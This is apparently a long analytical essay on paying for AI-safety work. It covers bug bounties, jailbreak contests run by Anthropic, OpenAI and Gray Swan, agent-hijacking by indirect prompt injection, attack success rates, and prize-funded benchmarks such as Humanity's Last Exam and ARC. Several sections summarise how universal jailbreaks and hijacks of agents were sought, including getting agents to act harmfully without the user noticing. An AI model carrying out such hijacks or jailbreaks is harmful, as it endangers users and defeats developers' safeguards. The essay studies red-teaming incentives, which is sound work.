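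Requiring proof works well against reports of invented flaws. One false report that Stenberg analyzes named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened. If the reporter had been required to include code that triggers the crash, a computer could have tested the claim in minutes. Proof is much less useful against reports of trivial flaws. Anthropic's 45 findings came with code to reproduce them, yet curl accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

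A buyer can also pay for fixes instead of reports. Curl runs about 200 automated checks on a proposed code change, so a maintainer doesn't have to look at it until it passes. Google is encouraging contestants to use its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements, while it redesigns its open-source bounty. Paying for fixes is harder with jailbreaks, because an outsider usually can't retrain a company's model.

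**Automated triage** uses software to sort reports before a person sees them. HackerOne has added AI tools to validate findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. If, for example, 50 of 1,000 reports are valid, and a filter passes 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the rest, reviewers receive 235 reports, of which 45 are valid. Checking reports at $200 each then costs $47,000 instead of $200,000, and the cost per valid finding falls from $4,000 to $1,044.

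The buyer loses five valid findings, possibly the most unusual ones, which a filter trained on past reports is least likely to recognise. A person should therefore read a random sample of the rejected reports. Contestants may also learn to write reports that pass the filter, particularly if they can use the same AI model.

HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that a project can deal with AI-generated reports without ending its bounty, but that open-source projects may find this harder because of their open principles and limited resources. An AI company with paid staff has more options. It could require a working demonstration with each report, run it automatically, and ask for a deposit only from people with no record of valid reports.

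### When the contestants are AI agents

AI agents can also enter contests directly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered their agent, CAI, in five capture-the-flag events in 2025. It won $50,000 in an event for AI teams only, solving 41 of 45 puzzles against 154 rivals. In an industrial-systems contest with more than 1,200 teams, it was first after seven hours and finished sixth after its makers stopped it halfway through. In another, it was 22nd of 8,129 teams when they stopped it after three hours.

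They conclude that puzzle contests of this kind are a "solved game" for well-designed agents. Their results are better evidence of CAI's speed than of that claim. In the industrial contest, CAI had run out of puzzles it could solve before they stopped it, while human teams kept scoring. But AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a buyer should now expect agents to do well in contests with clear goals and instant scoring.

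Once agents can win, the ranking depends less on the contestants' hacking skill and more on who has the best agent and the most computing power. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their specialised model cut the cost of processing a billion tokens (pieces of words) from $5,940 to $119, so entering may cost very little compared with the prize. An employer looking for talented people would learn less from such a ranking, as would a company that wants to know whether an unaided person can break its safeguards.

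Organisers can offer separate prizes for humans and agents, but they will have difficulty stopping people from secretly using AI in an online contest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead recommended contests in which teams defend their own systems while attacking other teams'. They thought these contests tested kinds of adaptation at which humans were still better than AI, though that advantage may not last.

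A company that only wants flaws found doesn't need to care who finds them, but it could pay far too much. If most contestants run the same few models, the winner may collect $25,000 for a flaw the company could have found with a $300 scan. The company should run the strongest agents it can get before opening the bounty, fix the flaws they find, and pay contestants for flaws the agents missed.

Cheap automated entry helps the buyer when checking is cheap too. At the earlier figures of a $1,000 bounty and findings worth $6,000, a $1 check breaks even if one report in 5,000 is valid. A company that can automatically rerun an attack, test a program on hidden data or verify a mathematical proof should therefore welcome thousands of entries from agents. A research essay, however, might take $2,000 of an expert's time to judge, and the buyer would then lose money unless at least 40% of entries were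 good.

Valid reports also differ greatly in value, which the share of valid reports doesn't measure. In September 2026, Anthropic's scanner helped one of the company's researchers find curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. Two months later, the scanner sent the batch in which most findings turned out to be trivial. A buyer who rejected every source with a low share of valid reports would have missed the vulnerability.

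## Paying people to break AI safeguards

Curl's maintainers had to read each report to find out whether it described a real flaw. A company testing a chat model can choose the forbidden questions in advance and have software check the answers, so hundreds of people can attack the model without overwhelming the company's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have run bounties like this, and Gray Swan runs contests for several companies and governments at once.

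### Anthropic's two rounds

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of a private bounty and a public one to test filters called constitutional classifiers. These filters check what users ask a model and what it answers, and block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Private round | Public week |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | February 3–10, 2025 |
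| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per person | About 16 | About 11 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Reward on offer | Up to $15,000 | $10,000 and $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The two rounds tested different systems. In the private round, contestants attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic had improved the filters by the public week, when all the questions were about chemical weapons.

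Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days of the public week, but four contestants did on the sixth and seventh days. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts them as four teams, one of which was a pair. One team had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another team's method borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two teams used several separate jailbreaks.

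An AI judge marked each answer by checking whether it shared enough detail with an answer from a model without safeguards. The judge refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of verdicts would have changed if it had run the judge again. Most contestants resubmitted, and Anthropic re-marked the entries of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. Its staff still had to decide which successes were universal, and $20,000 depended on that decision.

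### What the contestants earned

Anthropic offered no money when the public week began. Two days later, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It owed $30,000 under those rules but chose to reward the other two successful teams as well, paying $55,000 in total.

That comes to about $15 for each hour of work, or $8 if Anthropic had paid only the prizes it announced. Almost 99% of participants earned nothing, and the four successful teams received an average of $13,750. The extra $25,000 couldn't have made anyone work harder that week, because participants didn't know about it. It may have encouraged people to enter later rounds, as small awards did in Hofstetter and colleagues' experiment.

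In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) ran another private bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of filters it had not yet released. It invited people from its first programme, took applications from others, and kept the group small so that staff could respond quickly. When this bounty ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for its Claude Opus 4 model. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums.

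### What it means when nobody succeeds

Suppose that contestants find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour, and that every hour of work is independent and equally productive. The chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

If r is one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3), or about 5%. Anthropic's private round is therefore decent evidence against any higher rate, but it can't rule out this one. Dividing three by the number of hours is a quick way to get this limit.

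A rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attacks may still be too high for a company worried about chemical weapons. If a hundred people each spent ten hours attacking such a system, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them found a universal jailbreak.

The private round produced no universal jailbreaks and the public week produced one, which is also weak evidence that the prototype was stronger. At the public week's rate of one per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of work would produce none 44% of the time.

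However, the hours were probably not all alike. If full passes had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been about 0.7%, or 2.6% counting only the five days after Anthropic offered money. Either people worked much more towards the end or their later hours were more productive, perhaps because they had learned from earlier failures. In the second case, a contest that stops early can make a system look much safer than it is.

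Counting people instead of hours may be better. None of the 183 private contestants succeeded, so by the same rule, up to about 1.6% of similar people might have been able to. Anthropic can infer even less from the result about a team prepared to work for six months, since its contestants spent an average of 16 hours each.

Anthropic later had red-teamers test a new generation of the filters for more than 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Dividing three by 1,700 gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, which is weaker than the limit for the old prototype because the testers worked for fewer hours. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore little evidence that the new filters are better, but Anthropic has other evidence. For example, human red-teamers succeeded less than half as often after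 Anthropic began checking questions and answers together.

A large number of failed attacks can be misleading. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an informal contest in which anyone could email Irarrázaval's AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the file never leaked. But that is only about three emails per person, and most people couldn't learn from their failures because Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply. The attempts were also far from independent. The assistant handled emails in batches at first, and an obvious attack early in a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. After about 500 emails, its notes recorded that it was probably dealing with a security exercise.

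A buyer could make a null result more informative by planting a weakness. If contestants find the planted weakness quickly but nothing else, the buyer has some evidence that they were capable and tried hard. If they miss it, their failure to find anything else is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's biology bounty began as a series of short private campaigns and became a permanent programme. The early targets included ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online, and GPT‑5. The GPT‑5 round opened in August 2025, when the model was already in public use. OpenAI took applications for three weeks and asked each applicant for a brief track record and a 150-word plan. It also invited red-teamers it already trusted. To win the top prize, a contestant needed a prompt that worked from a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation.

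After running the bounty again for GPT‑5.5, OpenAI made it permanent in July 2026 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI now accepts applications at any time, and people who applied to the GPT‑5.5 round don't have to reapply. The target changes as new models come out, starting with GPT‑5.6. Contestants can therefore use what they learned from one model on the next.

OpenAI's announcement of the permanent programme gave no results from the earlier rounds, and contestants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't calculate what the work pays. If a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours of work, as it did in Anthropic's public week, a $50,000 reward would come to about $13.50 an hour. The reward would have to be $370,000 to average $100 an hour. These are averages over everyone who tries, so a specialist who expects to need only a hundred hours might find $50,000 very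 attractive. Vetting may help OpenAI if it picks out such people and keeps the number of rivals low.

### OpenAI's public safety bounty

The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 covers different failures. OpenAI lists three main kinds:

- agents that an attacker can hijack, or that take harmful or forbidden actions;
- leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, including information about its models' reasoning;
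- ways around the checks that OpenAI uses to stop fake, automated or banned accounts.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, as are answers that are merely rude or that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for a failure that isn't on the list if it leads directly to harm and there is a specific way to fix it. The exclusions probably save a lot of triage, because people can produce endless variations of a jailbreak that makes a model swear, and the company would have to check each one without being able to fix it separately.

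OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports together and can pass them between the two bounties, so contestants don't lose a reward by choosing the wrong one. The launch announcement listed no reward amounts. The top payout of almost $172,000 is for the security bounty. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI announced this payout along with plans for an AI-powered "security sprint" with outside researchers.

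OpenAI requires a hijack to work at least half the time, and checking this takes more than a few runs. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten runs. With fifty runs, its chance of wrongly passing is well under 1%. OpenAI can automate the runs, but each one uses computing power.

### How Gray Swan divides its prizes

Gray Swan (2024) reports that its first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that some models failed within minutes and that clever contestants could usually break the strongest ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

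A much larger contest followed in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants tried to make AI agents from several developers break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Gray Swan counted a "break" each time a contestant made one model misbehave in one of the listed ways. Contestants earned nothing more for repeating the same break.

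Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how it divided the $171,800, with new targets arriving in four waves.

| Prize | Total | Who could win it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | People with the most breaks: the top 40 in each of the first two waves, the top 60 in the third, and the top 100 overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone with breaks, in proportion to how many they had |
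| First-break bounties | $25,800 | The first person to make a given model fail on every target in a wave, at $300 each |
| Wrongly refused requests | $10,000 | The 20 people who found the most, at $500 each |
| Newcomer prizes | $5,000 | The first 50 new people to score a break, at $100 each |

The leaderboards give strong contestants a reason to keep going, while the shared pools pay people who have no chance of a high rank. An ordinary bounty costs the buyer more as findings increase, but a shared pool is fixed, so each finding earns less. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks share a $15,000 pool and earn $5 each. Gray Swan paid only people who had earned at least $100 in total, and carried smaller amounts over to later contests. This reduces the number of small payments and gives people a reason to come back.

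The prizes for wrongly refused requests helped the sponsors to see whether a model was hard to break only because it refused too much.

The rules banned automated tools, and contestants couldn't share breaks until 30 days after the contest. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, and anyone who tried to find out risked disqualification. If they had known, they might have concentrated on models with a poor reputation and made them look even worse.

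An AI panel judged each attempted break immediately. A contestant who disagreed could appeal to human experts from UK AISI or its American counterpart. This kept expert time for disputed cases, but contestants had no reason to appeal when the panel wrongly accepted a break.

### Thousands of successes, but fewer discoveries

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the spring contest. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. All 22 models failed on every kind of misbehaviour the contest tested.

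Gray Swan ran a smaller contest in late 2025, this time only on agent hijacking, with a prize fund of $40,000. To succeed, a contestant had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

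| Contest | Prize money | Per participant | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public week | $55,000 | $162 | $13,750 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | $171,800 | $86 | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 | $86 | $4.63 |

Anthropic paid about 5,000 times as much per success as Gray Swan did in the spring, mainly because it required much more. Anthropic's participants had to get detailed answers to all eight questions, whereas Gray Swan's only had to make one model misbehave once.

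Neither Gray Swan study reports hours worked, but Anthropic's contestants made about 81 attempts an hour. At that pace, the prize money would come to about $8 an hour in Gray Swan's spring contest and $12 in its later one. Agents usually take longer to respond than chat models, so the real figures may be lower. That pay alone would attract few professionals, although some contestants also want practice, a good ranking or the job interviews that Gray Swan and UK AISI offered the top ten.

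Contestants found far fewer different weaknesses than the number of successes suggests. The spring contest had 44 scenarios and 22 models, so there were at most 968 combinations, and contestants succeeded at least 64 times per combination on average. The rules encouraged repeats by paying different people for the same break, so a sponsor that only wanted a list of flaws paid for many duplicates.

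In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the text, which catches only exact copies. When they grouped successful attacks by similarity, they found one set of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

That set came from one person, and the next three most general sets each came entirely from a different person. Nine people contributed to the fifth. This suggests that a contest with hundreds of participants can still get its most widely applicable attacks from a handful of them, which is the heavy-tailed pattern that Drugov and Ryvkin modelled. However, these four may not have been the only ones with good ideas, because people may have adapted techniques they already knew.

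An attack's value also depended on which model it broke. Dziemian and colleagues selected a test set of attacks after the contest. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks selected from successes against Qwen3 VL, an easier target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer who wants attacks that work on many models should therefore pay more for breaking a model that is hard to break, but a shared pool that pays the same for every break encourages contestants to look for easier targets.

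Duplicate attacks can cause problems when a developer trains its models on the results. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. A buyer should group similar attacks before training on them or deciding what they are worth.

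### The contests of 2026

Gray Swan repeated its hijacking contest in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which makes AI models that anyone can download, sponsored a $300,000 contest in October with Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, tested models inside the kind of software that runs them as agents in commercial products. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2.

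Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people involved. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. It also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without safeguards. Participants in these contests are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements.

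By December 2026, Gray Swan had run 19 contests and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November contest, which tested 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT‑6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker also gives totals for a group of 4,508 red-teamers, without naming the contest or contests they entered. Of these, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once, averaging 133 breaks each.

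### Why a success rate doesn't measure risk in use

A success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions and get an overall rate of 12.7%, but dividing the same contest's 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts and get 3.2% for their contest. Most of the difference between 12.7% and 3.2% comes from the method of counting, so it isn't evidence that agents became four times as safe within a year.

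Contestants' choices also affect the rate. Reusing a working attack in twenty scenarios raises it, while spending a week on a difficult new idea lowers it, even though the new idea may be more dangerous. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, without the slowdown expected when people run out of new flaws. Repeated use of the same attacks could also produce that pattern.

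Contest conditions make some attacks easier than in real life. In the late 2025 contest, contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues also asked developers to switch off the extra filters that some of them normally use. In Anthropic's public week, contestants quickly learned from an AI judge whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and blocked new attacks.

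Other conditions make attacks harder. Dziemian and colleagues gave contestants one chance to influence the agent in each attempt, so the results leave out attacks that develop over several steps. A criminal who expects to steal a million dollars also has reason to work much longer than someone competing for a share of $40,000.

Even an accurate success rate would measure only part of the risk, which also depends on how often attackers try and how much harm each successful attack does. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, and one in 10,000 contains an attack. The agent would encounter an attack about every ten days. At Claude Opus 4.5's contest rate of 0.5%, an attack would succeed about every five and a half years. At the 8.5% rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to break, one would succeed about every four months. But real attackers don't have to repeat the contestants'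 failed attempts. If they all copied an attack that works half the time, one would succeed about every 20 days, whichever model the agent used.

Attack success rates from contests are more useful for comparing models that faced similar attackers under the same rules. CAISI says such comparisons can help people understand the risks of the models they might adopt. In the late 2025 contest, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The comparison is still imperfect, because a few skilled people had a large effect and the researchers usually tested each attack only once on each model.

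Another approach is to measure what an attacker would have to spend. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, testing all four under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A buyer can compare these costs with what an attacker could afford, which isn't possible with the percentage of contest attempts that succeed. But the costs apply only to the methods FAR.AI tried, and a contestant with a better method might jailbreak the same model for less.

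## Paying for test questions, benchmarks and evaluation tasks

Test questions are harder to check than jailbreaks, because a question that looks sensible and that every AI model fails can still have a wrong answer in the key. The buyer also needs hundreds of sound questions spread across a subject, so one brilliant question doesn't help much. The buyer is therefore closer to the one in Terwiesch and Xu's model who cares about average quality and does better by restricting entry.

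### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests, so the organisers wanted questions at the limit of expert knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe a $500,000 prize fund, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The public test has 2,500 questions, so at least 1,950 earned their writers no prize money.

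Each question went through several stages:

1. The contributor entered a question, an answer and a full explanation, and several leading models tried to answer it. The question went forward only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question between one and three reviews and helped the contributor to improve it. This left about 6,000 candidates.
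3. The organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept a private set to detect models that had learned the public ones.
4. After the release, the organisers paid people to report faulty questions. Scale Labs adds that they also removed questions that models with web search could look up, and replaced some of these from a backup pool.

The weak point was the second stage, where *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to verify an explanation in full if this would take more than five minutes. Cost is an obvious reason. At $100 an hour, an hour on each of 13,000 questions would have cost $1.3 million, more than twice the prize fund, while five minutes each would have cost about $108,000. But the organisers could have reserved the full hour for the 2,500 questions they planned to publish, at a cost of $250,000.

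### Why a filter for hard questions lets wrong answers through

A question with a wrong answer in the key nearly always passes the filter, because models are unlikely to make the same mistake as the writer and so are marked wrong. A question with a correct key passes only if it is too hard for the models.

Suppose that a share e of all the questions people try have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer a share s of the rest. If every question with a wrong key passes, the share of wrong keys among the questions that get through is

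e/(e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The table shows the result when 5% of the original questions have wrong keys.

| Sound questions that models answer correctly | Wrong keys among questions that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

About 19% of the attempts at HLE questions passed. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up about 27% of the questions that reached reviewers. Nobody knows the true share of attempts with wrong keys, and the 70,000 attempts probably include many revised versions of the same questions. A writer whose question the models can answer may keep editing it until they fail, and some of those edits will make the question ambiguous instead of harder.

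The table also shows that the problem gets worse as models improve. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. A three-week Kaggle contest accompanied it, offering $50,000 for tasks that leading models still get wrong, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Today's models get most simple questions right, so an entry they get wrong is quite likely to be faulty. A judge can check an everyday question in a minute or two, though, whereas one about organic chemistry takes longer.

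### The wrong answers in chemistry and biology

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of Earth's matter in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

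The organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They called this "disagreement" instead of error, noting that other expert-level tests have similar rates and that doctors often disagree about complex questions. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which was roughly the rule in FutureHouse's audit. So the two audits mostly differed in how much disagreement they required to count a question as faulty.

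In their rules, the organisers asked for questions with a single, unambiguous answer that experts would accept. A question that divides experts fails that standard, even though the organisers are right that a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. They also said they would develop HLE-Rolling, a version that changes over time.

In a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions with help from AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

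Their results allow a better estimate. GPT‑5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only test. The changed questions must therefore make up about a quarter of the test, because a 38-point gain on them raised the overall score by 10 points. Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share. Some of the changes only fixed notation, so the share of questions with wrong answers is lower.

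There is reason to be careful with these corrections, because Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops AI models, and they used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions to accept. Experts made the final decisions, but the process could still have moved some answers towards those that models tend to produce, which would raise the models' scores even if the original key was right.

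The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, replaced HLE with it in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, scoring 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. The best model in HLE's original results scored under 9%, although on a different set of questions.

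Dropping 1,500 questions reduces precision only slightly. For a model that gets 68% right, the standard deviation due to the choice of questions rises from about 0.9 percentage points to 1.5. A test whose answer key is wrong on 18% of its questions could understate a perfect model's score by 18 points, so a buyer should nearly always prefer a smaller set of questions that it has checked.

### Prizes for whole benchmarks

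Contestants submitted single questions to HLE, while other buyers have asked for complete tests. The Inverse Scaling Prize was for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety, offered prizes for benchmarks that measure or help reduce risks from AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge, described earlier, offered prizes for finding new flaws in a model.

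| Scheme | Prize money | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, 2024–25 | $500,000 | About 13,000 questions reached review | 50 prizes of $5,000 and 500 of $500 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 offered, $55,000 awarded | Fewer than 100 | 11 prizes of $5,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | About 100 | 3 prizes of $50,000 and 5 of $20,000 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge, 2025 | $500,000 | Up to five issues per team | 10 equal prizes planned |

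The Inverse Scaling Prize also offered a grand prize of $100,000 and up to five second prizes of $20,000. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), who ran it, awarded none of these because no entry met their standards for either. This saved the buyer $195,000, but it left contestants with an average of about $600 per entry, which is poor pay for designing a task, writing hundreds of examples and testing them on models of several sizes.

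One winning task, called hindsight neglect, gave models the odds of a bet and its result, and asked whether a person had been right to take it. In the examples that came with the question, every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. Larger models were more likely to wrongly infer from these examples that they should judge the bet by its result.

The effect often went away in bigger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google tested the 11 winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks, while on six others it fell and then rose again. OpenAI's GPT‑4, released in March 2023, answered every hindsight neglect question correctly. The contest had selected tasks on which models got worse over one range of sizes, so it isn't surprising that performance on many of them improved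 outside that range. The prize showed that an ability can get worse for a while as models grow, but it didn't produce a lasting list of dangerous trends.

SafeBench's winners have been used more in practice. Two of the $50,000 prizes went to Cybench, which contains 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests, and AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, used Cybench's tasks to test OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 and extended AgentDojo for the hijacking tests it published in January 2025.

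Both uses came before the Center for AI Safety announced the winners in spring 2025. The contest accepted benchmarks that researchers had already published, so it is hard to tell how much of the work would have happened anyway. An academic team may spend a year on a benchmark mainly to publish a paper, and a one-in-twelve chance of a prize probably doesn't affect that decision much. One clear advantage of paying for published work is that other researchers have had months to find its faults by the time the judges choose.

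Cybench also avoids HLE's main problem. Its tasks come from contests in which human teams had already found the hidden flags, which is good evidence that each task is solvable and its answer is right.

OpenAI planned to turn the confirmed findings from its gpt-oss challenge into a public evaluation dataset. Other developers could then check their models for the same flaws, but they could also train on the examples. A good score could therefore mean either that a developer had fixed the underlying weakness or that its model had learned those particular cases.

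### Paying for tasks in stages

An evaluation task for an AI agent takes much more work than an exam question. Someone has to build a simulated computer system, write instructions, prepare a scoring program and make sure the agent can't pass by taking a shortcut. Few people will do all this for a chance at a prize.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, offered bounties for evaluation tasks from December 2023. It wanted tasks that would take a skilled person at least two hours, and ideally some that would take more than twenty. METR paid small amounts for ideas, more for detailed specifications, and the most for tested, working tasks. Paying in stages let it reject a weak idea before anyone spent a week building it.

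UK AISI opened a similar scheme in November 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities and for software that helps models act as agents. Applicants first sent a proposal. If the institute selected it, they received some money in advance for computing costs and more for a successful result. This was closer to a small contract than to the bounties in earlier sections, because applicants knew before doing most of the work that the institute wanted it.

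Neither scheme has as clear a public record of entries and awards as the prizes do, so it is hard to say what an accepted task cost. METR's later work shows how expensive testing can be. Its HCAST collection, which it uses to estimate the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, has 189 tasks. To find out how long the tasks take people and whether they work as intended, METR collected 563 attempts by skilled people, who spent more than 1,500 hours on them. At $100 an hour, this testing would cost about $800 per task, which a buyer would have to budget for on top of the bounty.

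### ARC Prize, where contestants build the solver

ARC Prize is a series of capability research contests that pays for solutions to a benchmark's questions rather than for the questions. The organisers provide puzzles, known as ARC-AGI, and contestants submit software that solves them. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid.

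The first ARC contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In 2024 the foundation offered more than $1 million, over 50 times as much, and drew 1,430 teams, only about 57% more, though the larger prize may have made each team work harder. The best prize-winning score rose from about 20% to 53.5%. In 2025 the foundation moved to harder puzzles, and 1,455 teams entered. The winners, from NVIDIA, scored 24%.

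The grand prize required a score of 85%, and nobody claimed it in either year. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set of the original puzzles, but it used far more computing power than the contest allowed and wasn't eligible. The high threshold protected the foundation from paying for a modest result, but the limits on computing power determined who could reach it.

To collect a prize, teams had to publish their solutions so that others could build on them. MindsAI scored 55.5% in 2024, ahead of the official winner, but chose not to publish and gave up its claim to a prize. Because of the rule, the foundation did not get access to the year's best method, although the methods of the teams that accepted prizes became public. The contest attracted 47 papers in 2024 and 90 in 2025, some of which may be more useful to other researchers than the winning software.

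Keeping the scored puzzles private didn't fully protect them. The foundation found Google's Gemini 3 using the benchmark's numerical code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI. It concluded that developers had trained models on large amounts of similar material, intentionally or not. A developer could use a model to generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program and train on the results. Buyers therefore need private questions that also differ in kind from the public examples.

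For its third version, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own studio to build the tasks rather than asking contestants to write them. The tasks are small games that come without instructions, and the foundation tested them on people before accepting them. Software also made up to a million random moves in each game to check that no level beyond the first could be won by luck. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1% on these games. The foundation had confirmed that people could solve all of them, so the low scores were not due to impossible tasks.

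### Payment per item, ranked prizes and commissioned experts

A buyer who pays a fixed fee for each accepted question can predict the bill and order more at any time. But contributors will write whatever takes them the least time. They may send ten variations on one idea, or stick to subjects where hard questions are easy to invent. About 41% of HLE's questions are on mathematics and only 4% on engineering, though the organisers wanted an emphasis on mathematics. A buyer who wants even coverage should set a quota or a different price for each subject.

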